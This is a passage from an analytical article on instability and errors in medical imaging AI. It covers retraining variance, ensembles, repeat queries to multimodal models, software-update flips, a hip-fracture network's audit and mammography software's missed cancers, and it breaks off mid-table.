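In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) separated the two effects and proposed measures that developers could report routinely. One is the width of the range that holds the middle 95% of a patient's scores across retrained models. Another is the flip rate, the share of model pairs that classify the patient differently. If 20 of 100 models classify a patient as positive, 20 × 80 = 1,600 of the 4,950 possible pairs differ,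 so the flip rate is 32%.

They retrained each model 100 times on simulated patients and on records of heart attack patients, not on images. When a two-layer network learned from a new sample of 500 patients each time, its scores for a simulated patient with a true risk of 40% to 50%, just below the operating point, spanned 49 percentage points, and the flip rate was 40%. When only the random seed changed, the scores spanned 14 points and the flip rate was 6%. With 5,000 training patients, the figures were 15 points and 16% for new samples, and 9 points and 7% for new seeds. They call the two effects comparable in the abstract, which is fair for the larger training set but not for the smaller one.

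Scores can vary widely without producing flips. Among the heart attack patients, scores varied most for those at high risk, whose scores were far enough above the 7% operating point to stay above it.

Miller and Blume recommend choosing the more stable model when two are equally accurate, which in their tests meant logistic regression, a much simpler method. That advice is hard to apply to radiographs, where simple models are rarely as accurate. Lockfisch and colleagues found that a larger network could even be more stable. On retinal scans, moving from a small to a large version of one design raised accuracy from 87% to 91% and increased the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed by 10 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger version was no more accurate or stable overall, but about 5% of the images changed from unanimous to split or the reverse.

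### What averaging removes and what it keeps

The simplest remedy is to train several networks and average their scores. When Zech and colleagues averaged groups of ten, the mean coefficient of variation fell from 0.543 to 0.169. If the runs are independent, averaging K of them divides the standard deviation by √K, so a fall to about 0.543/√10, or 0.172, is expected even if all the networks are badly wrong.

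Let b be the difference between the correct score for a patient and the score that such networks give on average, and let σ be the standard deviation between networks. The expected squared error of an average of K networks is

b² + σ²/K

More networks shrink only the second term. The following invented example has two patients, both with the disease, and an operating point of 0.50:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average |
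|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Patient B | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A hospital that used only network 2 would miss patient A, and averaging the three networks' scores prevents that. All three networks miss patient B, so the average does too. Adding a hundred more networks of the same kind would probably still give an average near 0.08.

Combining networks by majority vote can also make an erratic miss more consistent. Suppose that 60% of the networks a developer could have trained would miss a particular tumour. If the developer combined 11 of these networks, 75% of the possible groups would miss it. With 101 networks, 98% of the groups would miss it.

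The figures from Lockfisch and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many errors averaging can't correct. When two networks choose between two answers and disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. On chest X-rays, each copy was wrong about 17% of the time, and two copies disagreed about 3% of the time. Each copy was therefore wrong alone on about 1.5% of the X-rays, and both were wrong on about 15.5%, so they shared roughly nine tenths of their errors. On breast ultrasound, between half and three quarters of the errors were shared.

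One possible reason for the large share on chest X-rays is how the researchers handled uncertain training labels. They counted these labels as positive for three of the five findings they tested and negative for the other two, and they trained every copy on the same resulting labels.

The same team suggests letting a group of networks answer only when all its members agree, and passing other cases to a radiologist. This raised accuracy on the cases the group did answer, and five networks were enough for a substantial improvement. The method would send patient A to a radiologist but return a unanimous "no disease" for patient B. Larger groups also pass more cases to radiologists. If 90% of networks would call a patient positive, two will agree on that answer 81% of the time, five 59% of the time and ten only 35% of the time. Dropout averaging takes less computation because it needs only one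 trained network, but it doesn't correct shared errors either.

### Asking a multimodal model again

General multimodal models, such as ChatGPT, are language models that accept images as well as text. Their wording is partly random, so submitting the same image twice can produce different answers.

How much the answers vary depends on how researchers repeat the question. In *Quantitative estimation of pleural effusion volume on chest radiography*, Schiller, Pristoupil and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 to estimate the volume of fluid around the lungs of 88 patients. They prompted it to repeat the analysis three more times in the same response, and the four estimates had an intraclass correlation of 0.99. This is weak evidence of repeatability, because the model had access to its earlier estimates when it produced the later ones. When the researchers submitted 20 of the radiographs again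 in new sessions about two months later, the correlation was 0.88. Two radiologists who repeated their own estimates after at least four weeks had correlations of 0.87 and 0.91.

The model was about as repeatable and as inaccurate as the radiologists. Its estimates differed from the CT measurement by an average of 264 millilitres, compared with 300 and 250 for the radiologists. The typical effusion was only 389 millilitres. The model also produced confidence ratings, but these didn't predict the size of its errors, so a hospital couldn't have used them to decide which estimates to check.

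In *Hierarchical Reasoning Gates for Multimodal Large Language Models in Dental Image Interpretation*, De Menezes, Malaspina and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 the same 40 X-rays of impacted lower molars twice, in separate sessions, with each of three prompts. The two runs always agreed on the side of the jaw, but they agreed on the tooth number in 90% to 95% of cases and on the angle of the tooth in 75% to 88%.

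The hardest item was judging how close the tooth lay to the canal that carries the lower jaw's nerve. With a short, plain prompt, the model repeated its answer in 92.5% of cases but was right in 17.5%. With a long prompt that made it check each step, it was right in 77.5% but repeated its answer in 52.5%. Asking again would have exposed few of the errors made with the plain prompt, because the model usually gave the same wrong answer.

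The 77.5% accuracy figure is uncertain. If both runs had been that accurate and each film had only one acceptable answer, the runs would have agreed on at least 55% of the films. They agreed on fewer, so either the second run was less accurate or the scoring allowed more than one answer for some films. Two dentists who also marked the model's answers on this item agreed with the radiologist's marks only 37.5% of the time.

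In October 2026, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, in *ClinEdge*, reported inconsistent answers from widely used systems. They chose 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, that they expected to be difficult, and tested seven systems on them, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Only 47 of the 224 answers passed. In one case, a 73-year-old woman had knee pain after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. ChatGPT's diagnosis on the test date differed from the one it had given on an earlier date. The researchers logged several such changes but graded only one response per case from each system, so they can't say how common the changes are. It is also impossible to tell from the log whether the changes happened by chance or because the company had changed the model in between.

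Six of the cases appeared both as multiple-choice questions and as open questions. In 16 of 42 comparisons (38%), a system passed one version and failed the other. This figure is not a reliable measure of how often the wording changed a system's conclusion, because an open answer could pass by describing every reasonable option, and without repeated runs of the same version we can't tell how many verdicts would have changed anyway. A second system was not a fully independent check, since most systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice questions.

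### Installing a software update

A hospital that installs an update usually gets a retrained network, often with a new design and new training images. Software researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A rise in overall accuracy can hide many negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that they can include cases the old version was confident about.

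Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography program, on 117,709 examinations from Norway. The program scores each examination from 1 to 10 and gives about a tenth of them the top score. The table counts the cancers with that score:

| | Old version | New version | Rose to 10 | Fell below 10 |
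|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| 200 cancers found between screenings | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

The update clearly helped with the first group, although both radiologists had found 3 of the 11 cancers rated at least moderately suspicious. In the second group, the result changed for 47 of the 200 women, even though the totals were almost the same, at 90 and 89. Of the 90 cancers that the old version had given the top score, 24 (27%) no longer got it from the new version.

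An update can also shift the scale of scores. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, tested two versions of a tuberculosis screening program on 2,708 people in Vietnam. The median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 on the same films, so a clinic comparing a patient's scores from before and after the update might have concluded that the patient was getting worse. At the old threshold of 0.217, sensitivity rose from 90.4% to 96.4%, but specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. Keeping that threshold would have meant 570 more laboratory tests to find 17 more cases. Raising it to 0.480 brought sensitivity back to 90.4% and specificity to 43.2%. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, gave a similar warning about a competing program.

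Updating the imaging equipment can also change an AI program's answers. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems* (2023) reports that the share of women an unchanged AI program would have recalled roughly tripled after the mammography machines got new software.

Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new network partly to match the old one's answers, or by averaging several networks, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Matching the old answers presumably preserves some of the old errors too. It is difficult to predict which correct answers will become wrong after an update. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign that worked across updates.

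Some updates bring no improvement, because a developer who tries many versions and keeps the one with the best validation score is partly selecting for luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured this on tabular data, some of it clinical. Depending on the dataset, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that looked better on validation data failed to improve results on new data or made them worse. For gains of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Choosing the update on one part of the data, judging it on another, and requiring a clear margin cut the overall share to 1.7% or less. An update that improves average performance can still give wrong answers for some patients the old version got right.

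Before switching, a hospital can run both versions on its own recent examinations, choose a new operating point, and ask a radiologist to read only the cases on which the versions disagree. *Monitoring AI software updates in mammography* describes a comparison of two versions on test sets with known answers, which Britain's breast screening programme uses to check its human readers. A hospital needs known answers to find the cancers that both versions rate too low. In Norway, 37 of the cancers found at screening and 87 of those found between screenings scored below 10 with both versions, and a review of disagreements would have missed most of them.

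## A hip-fracture network that missed an obvious fracture

The hip network from Adelaide made ten errors on its 400 test images, few enough for a radiologist to examine one by one. Three were in hips with diseased or deformed bone, which suggests a consistent failure. In another, the network missed a plainly displaced fracture, and nobody has established how that image differed from the others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described these errors in their 2022 study.

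### The images and the readers

The team started with 64,858 pelvic X-ray studies from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, taken between 2005 and 2015. About half included a frontal film. Software split each frontal film into images of the left and right hips, and the team removed 18,981 hips with metal from earlier operations, because fractures in such hips look different. That left 50,363 hips. The team randomly chose 4,577 of these from emergency patients as the test pool and trained the network on the other 45,786, of which 4,861 (11%) had a fracture.

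For the reader test, the team drew 200 fractured and 200 healthy hips from the pool, about as many as busy clinicians would agree to read. Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the films on diagnostic monitors, knowing only that each patient had come to an emergency department. Their AUC was 0.969 (95% interval 0.960 to 0.978), and the network's was 0.994 (0.988 to 0.999). Three more radiologists, who used ordinary hospital monitors, had an AUC of 0.943, and five doctors from other specialties had an AUC of 0.902.

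The size of the network's lead depends partly on how the researchers scored the readers' answers. Readers could answer "definitely", "likely", "likely not" or "no fracture", and the researchers counted only "definitely" as positive because they wanted to know whether the network could spare patients further scans. When they also counted "likely" as positive, the five radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985. The interval around that figure, 0.958 to 1.000, includes the network's result.

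The two sensitivities are similar by design. Oakden-Rayner (2021), in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, a doctoral thesis that contains a draft of the study, explains that the team chose the operating point of 0.62 to match the sensitivity of the most sensitive reader, about 95%. They chose it using development images, not the test images. The network found 95.5% of the test fractures (95% interval 91.8% to 97.9%) and the best radiologist found 94.5%, a difference of two fractures. Specificity is a more informative comparison, at 99.5% for the network (one false alarm) and 97.5% for the radiologist (five false alarms).

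The article's text gives the errors as "nine false negatives and one false negative". The second must be the one false alarm.

### Three errors in six abnormal hips

The team first checked groups it had defined in advance, such as age bands and types of fracture. A radiologist then looked through the ten errors for anything else they had in common, as part of an algorithmic audit (a structured search for the ways a system fails). Abnormal bone appeared suspiciously often. A second pass through all 400 images found six hips with abnormal bone. They had either Paget's disease, in which bone breaks down and regrows in a coarse, disordered pattern, or a severely deformed femoral head, the ball of the joint.

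*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper that Oakden-Rayner co-wrote, shows all six hips. The network was right about two hips without fractures and one with a fracture, missed two fractures and raised one false alarm. Its error rate was 50% in this group, compared with 2.5% in the whole test. The errors went in both directions, which suggests that the network misreads the unusual bone itself and not just one kind of fracture in it. This may be because such hips are rare, as they made up only 1.5% of the test.

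Six cases are too few for a reliable rate. The 95% confidence interval for three errors in six cases is about 12% to 88%. Even 12% is well above the overall error rate of 2.5%, and six hips picked at random from the 400 would include three or more of the ten errors only about once in 4,600 times. But these hips were not picked at random. The radiologist noticed abnormal bone because it appeared among the errors, then defined a group around it that combines two rather different conditions. Anyone who searches ten errors for a shared feature may find one by chance, and neither calculation accounts for that.

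Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected this objection. They say an audit is meant to discover possible sources of poor performance, not to demonstrate a statistically robust effect, and they ran no significance tests on the groups. Liu and colleagues also say that such findings need confirmation in a larger sample. This is a fair defence of treating the 50% figure as a lead for further study. But the study's abstract makes a stronger claim by listing the higher error rate in abnormal bones among the barriers to safe use that the evaluation "identified".

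The team could have used a larger sample, because it had already run the network on all 4,577 hips in the pool. If abnormal bone was as common there as in the reader test, the remaining 4,177 hips included about 60 more cases. An error rate of 50% in 60 hips would have a confidence interval of about 37% to 63%. Someone would have had to search the pool for these hips, ideally without seeing the network's answers.

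Liu and colleagues suggest that a hospital could exclude deformed hips from the network's intended use if further monitoring confirms the problem. Without the six abnormal hips, the network would have missed 7 of 197 fractures and raised no false alarms. But a person or another program would first have to recognise the abnormal bone. The Adelaide system already excludes hips with metal in them, which are much easier to spot.

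### The displaced fracture

The other seven errors were all missed fractures. The radiologist found no new pattern among them, but one was surprising. In that X-ray the bone had moved well out of line, and the outer edge of the femoral neck, the short section of bone between the ball and the shaft, was clearly broken. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* quotes Oakden-Rayner as calling it "an extremely obvious fracture". Liu and colleagues use almost the same words for the two missed fractures in abnormal bone, so missing an obvious fracture is not always an erratic error.

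This miss looks erratic because the network did so well on similar fractures:

| Displacement | Fractures | Network's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Mild | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Moderate | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severe | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

The radiologists' figures are rougher than the network's because each radiologist contributed only one pair of sensitivity and specificity values, and the researchers fitted a curve through the five pairs.

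A network with an AUC of 1.000 can still miss a fracture, because the AUC measures only ranking. If a fracture scores 0.50 and every healthy hip scores less, the AUC is exactly 1, but the network misses the fracture at an operating point of 0.62. That can't fully explain this case, because one healthy hip scored above 0.62 and therefore outranked the missed fracture. The true AUC must have been slightly below 1.

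Rounding can hide the difference. Suppose that the missed fracture was one of the 74 severe ones and that the other 73 all scored above the 200 healthy hips. There are 74 × 200 = 14,800 pairs of a fracture and a healthy hip. If the missed fracture scored below k of the healthy hips, then

AUC = 1 − k/14,800

| Healthy hips that outrank the missed fracture (k) | AUC | AUC as printed |
|---|---|---|
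| 1 | 0.99993 | 1.000 |
| 7 | 0.99953 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.99946 | 0.999 |
| 200 | 0.98649 | 0.986 |

Up to seven healthy hips could rank above the fracture without changing the reported value, or up to five if the fracture belonged to the moderate group, which has 11,200 pairs.

If the printed AUC is correct, the missed fracture scored higher than at least 193 of the 200 healthy hips. A lower operating point would then have caught it with at most seven false alarms, and the network would have been much closer to a correct answer than the word "missed" suggests.

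The published figures aren't consistent enough to rely on this. The four grades of displacement cover all 200 fractures, so their AUCs, weighted by the number of fractures, should average to the overall 0.994. They average 0.998, and the study's AUCs by fracture location average 0.996. Either the researchers compared the groups with different sets of healthy hips or some of the figures are wrong. Based on the overall AUC alone, the missed fracture could have scored below every healthy hip, which would account for 200 of the roughly 240 pairs of fractured and healthy hips that the network misordered.

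### A false Shenton's line

The researchers made saliency maps, which colour each region of an image by how much it contributed to the score. They used a common method called Grad-CAM, which is easiest to follow in a network like the chest classifier described earlier. That network averages its values over a grid and then takes a weighted sum of the averages. Taking the weighted sum at each grid point first and then averaging gives the same result, so the sum at a point is that point's contribution. Grad-CAM sets negative contributions to zero and colours each point by the resulting value.

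In the hip network's maps, the colour tended to fall on the inner edge of the femoral neck, where radiologists also look. On a normal film, this edge and the lower edge of the pubic bone form a smooth arc called Shenton's line, and a break in the arc is a sign of a fracture. The maps almost never showed strong colour along the outer edge of the neck, even when that edge was clearly broken and even when the network was right.

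On the X-ray of the missed fracture, a reader can still trace a plausible unbroken arc along the inner side of the hip. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues guess that the displaced bone fragments happened to line up into this false Shenton's line, which led the network to treat the hip as intact.

The maps give this reasonable guess little support. A map of the fracture score leaves out anything that lowered the score, as a false Shenton's line would have. The grid is also coarse, and a coloured patch doesn't show which feature inside it affected the score. A 2021 paper by Oakden-Rayner, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Andrew Beam, reprinted in Oakden-Rayner's thesis, makes a broader case against reading such maps one at a time. In some of the experiments it describes, untrained networks produced reassuring maps. In others, small changes to an image made the network's answer wrong but barely changed the map.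 The paper argues that maps are more informative in aggregate. By that standard, the lack of colour along the outer edge in film after film is better evidence than any explanation based on a single film.

A single case can't show whether the unbroken arc explains the miss, because that film may differ from the others in many ways, including the angle of the leg. The researchers could first check how many of the displaced fractures that the network caught also left a plausible unbroken arc. If many did, the arc would not explain the miss. They don't report this count, and they concede that "little can be determined from this single error". They could also edit the film to break the arc and see whether the score rises. More misses of the same kind would help, but they may be hard to find. In the team's 2020 work on hidden subgroups, the network missed only one of 228 severely displaced fractures.

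If the explanation proved correct, the error would be consistent, and radiologists could look for the property that predicts it. For now, it is erratic only in the sense that no known property predicts it. The study had almost no way to test whether the network would repeat the miss on a near-duplicate film, because the pool held 2,490 films from 2,449 patients, so at most 41 had more than one. The team also tested only one trained network, and a retrained copy might have caught the fracture. Reliance on hospital routine is a less likely cause, because the Adelaide network did equally well in the matched comparison that Badgeley and colleagues devised.

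### The same operating point at Stanford

The study's largest loss of sensitivity occurred at Stanford and had nothing to do with abnormal bone or one strange film. At the old operating point, the network missed 10 of 40 fractures there, so sensitivity fell to 75.0%, although the AUC hardly changed. No healthy hip there scored above 0.62.

A new threshold can correct most of the Stanford misses, but not the errors on abnormal hips in Adelaide. Two fractures there scored below 0.62 and one healthy hip scored above it, so no threshold could have classified all three correctly. The displaced fracture was an isolated case that scored far lower than other displaced fractures from the same hospital, whereas at Stanford a quarter of the fractures fell below the threshold. The Stanford misses are consistent in the sense that they share a hospital, but the remedy is to adjust the threshold, without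 retraining the network or excluding any patients.

The right threshold is hard to determine from so few films. The researchers wanted a sensitivity above 95%, which with 40 fractures means catching at least 39. The threshold therefore has to lie below the second-lowest score of any fracture, and one unusual film can move it a long way. This may be partly why they had to lower it to 0.0001. They also chose that threshold and measured its performance on the same 81 hips, so their results for it are probably somewhat too good. The fall in sensitivity is not in doubt, since the 95% confidence interval for detecting 30 of 40 fractures is about 59% to 87%.

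Nobody has explained the shift. In the thesis draft, the researchers say that they have no reasonable explanation, and that a network with a stable AUC should also have fairly stable sensitivity and specificity. The published article omits that remark. The AUC doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so it can stay stable while sensitivity and specificity change, though it is natural to expect otherwise.

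### Trials since the audit

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ended their paper by announcing a randomised trial of the network in a clinic. Neither that trial nor a second audit seems to have followed, so the evidence on abnormal bone still comes from only six hips.

A different product, RBfracture, made by the Danish company Radiobotics, has got further. Oxford University Hospitals' *UK's first randomised controlled trial of AI-assisted fracture detection in ED launched* (2025) announced a trial of it in four groups of English hospitals. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department*, lists Radiobotics as the funder and December 2026 as the planned end. The protocol by Novak, Vaz and colleagues, in *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, describes a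 cluster-randomised design, which assigns whole groups instead of individual patients to use the software or not. Such a trial can show whether the software helps on average, but it is unlikely to reveal a failure as rare as the missed displaced fracture in Adelaide unless a radiologist also reviews the software's errors one at a time.

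## Typical breast cancers missed by mammography software

The displaced hip fracture in Adelaide is a single case, so it can't show how often networks overlook textbook disease. Breast screening offers better evidence because researchers have run a few commercial programs on hundreds of confirmed cancers, and radiologists have then examined how the missed ones looked.

### The signs of breast cancer on a mammogram

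A screening examination usually consists of two X-ray views of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. Fat looks dark, while glandular tissue and tumours both look white, so glandular tissue can hide a tumour. Radiologists grade breast density from A (almost entirely fat) to D (extremely dense) and call grades C and D dense.

The textbook sign of breast cancer is a spiculated mass, a white lump with fine lines radiating from its edge. Other masses have smooth or blurred edges. Architectural distortion can produce similar lines without a lump at the centre. An asymmetry is an area that looks whiter than the same area of the other breast. Microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium) are also common in healthy women, so radiologists judge them by their shape and arrangement. Fine branching specks are suspicious, while hazy ("amorphous") ones are hard to interpret.

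A spiculated mass is strong evidence of cancer. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) examined Norwegian mammograms that two programs had both scored in their top 5%. Spiculated masses were the most common sign of cancer, appearing in 35 of 120 cases (29%). The programs marked no spiculated masses in 120 women who remained free of cancer for up to six years.

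### Six spiculated masses in Malmö

In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020) studied whether radiologists could skip the examinations that software rates as low risk. They ran an early version of Transpara on 9,581 examinations from Malmö, Sweden, where radiologists had found 68 cancers. About half the examinations scored 5 or lower out of 10, and these included seven of the cancers (10.3%). With so few cancers, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 18%.

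Three breast radiologists reviewed the seven missed cancers. Six looked like spiculated masses, and the panel judged all but one of the seven clearly visible. The exception, a 20-millimetre tumour, didn't show on the mammogram, and radiologists had recalled that woman because of an enlarged lymph node. Three of the visible tumours were slow-growing and no more than 7 millimetres across, but two others measured 20 millimetres. Lång and colleagues could not explain why the software missed these cancers.

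The panel had the pathology reports, and a tumour is easier to see when the reader knows it is there. But the original radiologists had found the same cancers without those reports, so hindsight can't fully explain why the panel could see them. These are probably the best-documented cases of software missing typical breast cancers.

For years, the Malmö study was almost the only one to describe how missed tumours looked on the mammogram. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven studies with a total of 447,676 examinations and found such descriptions only in that one. Their summary places all six spiculated masses in dense breasts. According to the original article, six of the seven women had dense breasts, so one of the spiculated masses may have been in a fattier breast.

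A later version of Transpara gave far fewer cancers such low scores. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, found that 15 of the 949 cancers detected at screening (1.6%) scored 5 or lower. At that rate, about one of the 68 Malmö cancers would have had a low score. The software had improved, but the mammography machines and the women also differed between the studies, so the update may not explain the whole difference.

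The cancers that still got low scores in Norway were rarely obvious. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Koch, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), four radiologists reviewed 24 cancers that scored 7 or lower. They classified 17 as masses, a category separate from spiculated masses. They considered only five of the 24 suspicious enough to count as misses by the software. The other 19 looked normal or probably benign to them, even though they knew that cancer was present.

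Radiologists had probably recalled many of these women because something had changed since their last mammogram. Of the 24 lesions, 14 were new and five were growing asymmetries, but the software didn't compare images over time, and a lesion that is suspicious only because it is new doesn't look typical in any single image. A Korean team gave the same explanation for some of the misses in a screening trial. Yee reports in *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* that the software in that trial missed about 10% of 148 cancers, including 12 that radiologists had found.

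### What "actionable" means

In the largest study of what missed cancers look like, Ok Hee Woo's team in Seoul tested Lunit's mammography program on 1,097 invasive cancers in 1,082 women. The program missed 154 of the cancers (14%), according to Yee, in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*. The team counted a cancer as missed if the software did not mark its exact location. Three radiologists, who did not know which cancers the software had missed, classified each one as "actionable" or "under threshold". They considered 95 of the 154 misses (61.7%) actionable.

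An actionable cancer is one that looks suspicious enough to justify further tests. It doesn't have to look like a textbook case or be easy to find. The reasons that the reviewers gave for the 95 misses suggest that many were difficult:

| Reason for the miss | Actionable cancers |
|---|---|
| Dense tissue over the tumour | 56 |
| Location outside the main glandular tissue | 22 |
| Architectural distortion | 12 |
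| Amorphous microcalcifications | 5 |

Missed cancers outside the glandular tissue were most often in the layer of fat behind it or beneath the nipple, according to Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers*. Sung Eun Song, one of the researchers, says in RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* that radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers the software missed.

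Some of the 95 did have a textbook feature. One was a 1.1-centimetre spiculated mass in a 42-year-old woman, which all three radiologists considered suspicious but the software scored too low to mark. The reviewers blamed the overlying dense tissue, so the mass was typical in shape but partly hidden. We can't tell how many of the other actionable misses were similar, because the reasons given are possible causes of the miss, and a spiculated mass could fall under several of them.

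The reasons are also uncertain because the reviewers who assigned them knew that the software had missed these cancers. As with the tubes in the emergency chest X-rays, testing the reasons would require a comparison with cases that the software got right.

### Why the miss rate matters

A sign can be common among missed cancers simply because it is common among all cancers. Spiculated masses were the most common sign among the misses in Malmö and also among the high-scoring cancers in Norway, and there is no contradiction between the two findings. To find out whether a sign makes a miss more likely, researchers have to count the cancers with that sign that the software found as well as those it missed. The relation is

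miss rate for a sign = overall miss rate × (share of misses with the sign ÷ share of all cancers with the sign)

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, give the necessary counts for a French program and 95 cancers:

| Main sign | Cancers | Share of cancers | Missed | Share of misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
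| Mass without calcifications | 68 | 72% | 7 | 88% | 10% |
| Architectural distortion | 9 | 9% | 1 | 12% | 11% |
| Any other | 18 | 19% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 95 | 100% | 8 | 100% | 8% |

The program missed about the same proportion of masses as of distortions, so the fact that seven of the eight missed cancers were masses does not show that masses are a particular weakness. If every cancer had been equally likely to be missed, at least seven of the eight misses would have been masses more than a quarter of the time. The true miss rates may be higher, because the paper also reports a sensitivity of about 84%, which would mean about 15 misses instead of eight.

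The same reasoning gives a minimum miss rate for spiculated masses in Malmö. Lång and colleagues classified 65 of the 68 cancers by appearance, and the main sign in 14 of these was calcifications, so at most 51 could have been spiculated masses. Six spiculated masses had low scores, which puts their miss rate at 12% or more, slightly above the overall rate of 10%. Among the high-scoring cancers in Norway, 29% were spiculated masses. If the same share applied to the 61 cancers with higher scores in Malmö, there would have been about 24 spiculated masses in total, and the miss rate would have been about 25%. The early version of Transpara may therefore have been weak at detecting spiculated masses, the textbook sign of breast cancer.

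The same assumption gives a much lower figure for the newer version. If 29% of the 949 Norwegian cancers were spiculated masses, there were about 275. The radiologists classified 17 of the 24 low-scoring cancers they reviewed as ordinary masses, so at most seven could have been spiculated. Fewer than 3% of spiculated masses would then have scored 7 or lower. This estimate is rough because the 29% comes from a different hospital and from cancers that two other programs had scored highly. It also excludes cancers that scored 8 or 9, which count as misses when the operating point is 10.

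Two other studies give miss rates by appearance. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, ran Transpara alongside radiologists in a German programme that found 115 cancers, 99 of them invasive. Arce, Vijay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*, tested an American program on 153 lobular cancers, a type that often spreads through the breast in single cells without forming a clear lump. The table shows how many cancers the software missed in each study:

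| Appearance | Sossavi and colleagues | Lehnen and colleagues (invasive only) | Arce and colleagues (lobular only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 7 of 68 (10%) | 6 of 35 (17%) | 15 of 74 (20%) |
| Spiculated mass | – | – | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Architectural distortion | 1 of 9 (11%) | 3 of 36 (8%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Asymmetry | 0 of 7 | – | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| Microcalcifications, with or without a mass | 0 of 9 | 2 of 28 (7%) | 0 of 34 |

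Only Arce and colleagues report spiculated masses separately. Their software missed 14% of them (95% interval 5% to 29%), which is high for a textbook sign of cancer. It missed 20% of all the lobular cancers, so spiculated masses were probably no harder for it to detect than the average lobular cancer.

The true miss rate could be even higher, because some of the detections may have been luck. The American program placed an average of 3.9 false marks on each mammogram, and Arce and colleagues counted any mark that overlapped the suspicious area as a detection.

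The share of cancers missed varies most for distortion, from 8% to 45%, partly because studies define distortion differently. Lehnen and colleagues counted radiating lines without a central mass as distortion, and also included distortions that accompany a mass. Many of these cancers probably resembled the spiculated masses in other studies. Cancer type explains the difference less easily, because Transpara found 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers in the German study. The earlier mammography study that adjusted for density, race and age also found that software had more trouble with distortion, so distortion may be a consistent weakness of some programs but not of others.

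The German misses also depended heavily on the operating point. Seven of the 11 missed invasive cancers scored 9, one step below the score of 10 that counted as positive. The clearest failures were three cancers that scored 2, 6 and 7. All three were dangerous triple-negative tumours, which lack the three markers doctors use to choose targeted drugs. They looked like plain masses without distortion or calcifications, which isn't the textbook appearance of breast cancer.

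In another German case, the software gave the examination a score of 10 because of something in the right breast, but the cancer was in the left. Lehnen and colleagues correctly counted this as a miss. A study that recorded only the highest score for each examination would have counted it as a success.

### Small tumours and dense breasts

Tumour size predicts misses more reliably than any of these signs. *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* (Hall, 2025) reports that 81.8% of the cancers the software missed in Seoul were no larger than 2 centimetres, compared with 61% of those it found. One sentence in the article reverses the size comparison, but the researchers' own words make the direction clear. These percentages imply that the software missed about 18% of the smaller tumours and 7% of the larger ones.

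The cancers that software misses may also be smaller than those that radiologists miss. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which Lunit's program and at least one radiologist had disagreed. The 15 that the software missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for the 11 that radiologists missed.

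Fourteen radiologists then reviewed the images with no other information about the patients. They described the lesion as very visible in 17% of readings of the software's misses and 26% of readings of the radiologists' misses. Masses were the most common type in both groups, at about 41% of readings. The study does not support the idea that software typically misses large, obvious tumours that people find. But it included few cancers, the reviewers often disagreed, and one dissenting radiologist was enough to put a cancer in either group.

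The effect of breast density is harder to establish. Six of the seven women in Malmö had dense breasts, and the reviewers in Seoul blamed dense tissue for 59% of the actionable misses. But more than 70% of the women in Seoul had dense breasts, so many of the misses would have been in dense breasts even if density made no difference.

Dense breasts were about six times as common among the low-scoring Norwegian cancers (six of 24, or 25%) as among 126 randomly chosen cancers with the top score (five, or 4%). Leaving out this comparison group can also make density look harmless, because most of the low-scoring cancers were not in dense breasts.

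A larger Norwegian study points the other way. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 examinations and uses an automated measure of density. The table shows how many cancers had the top score of 10:

| | Fatty breasts | Extremely dense breasts |
|---|---|---|
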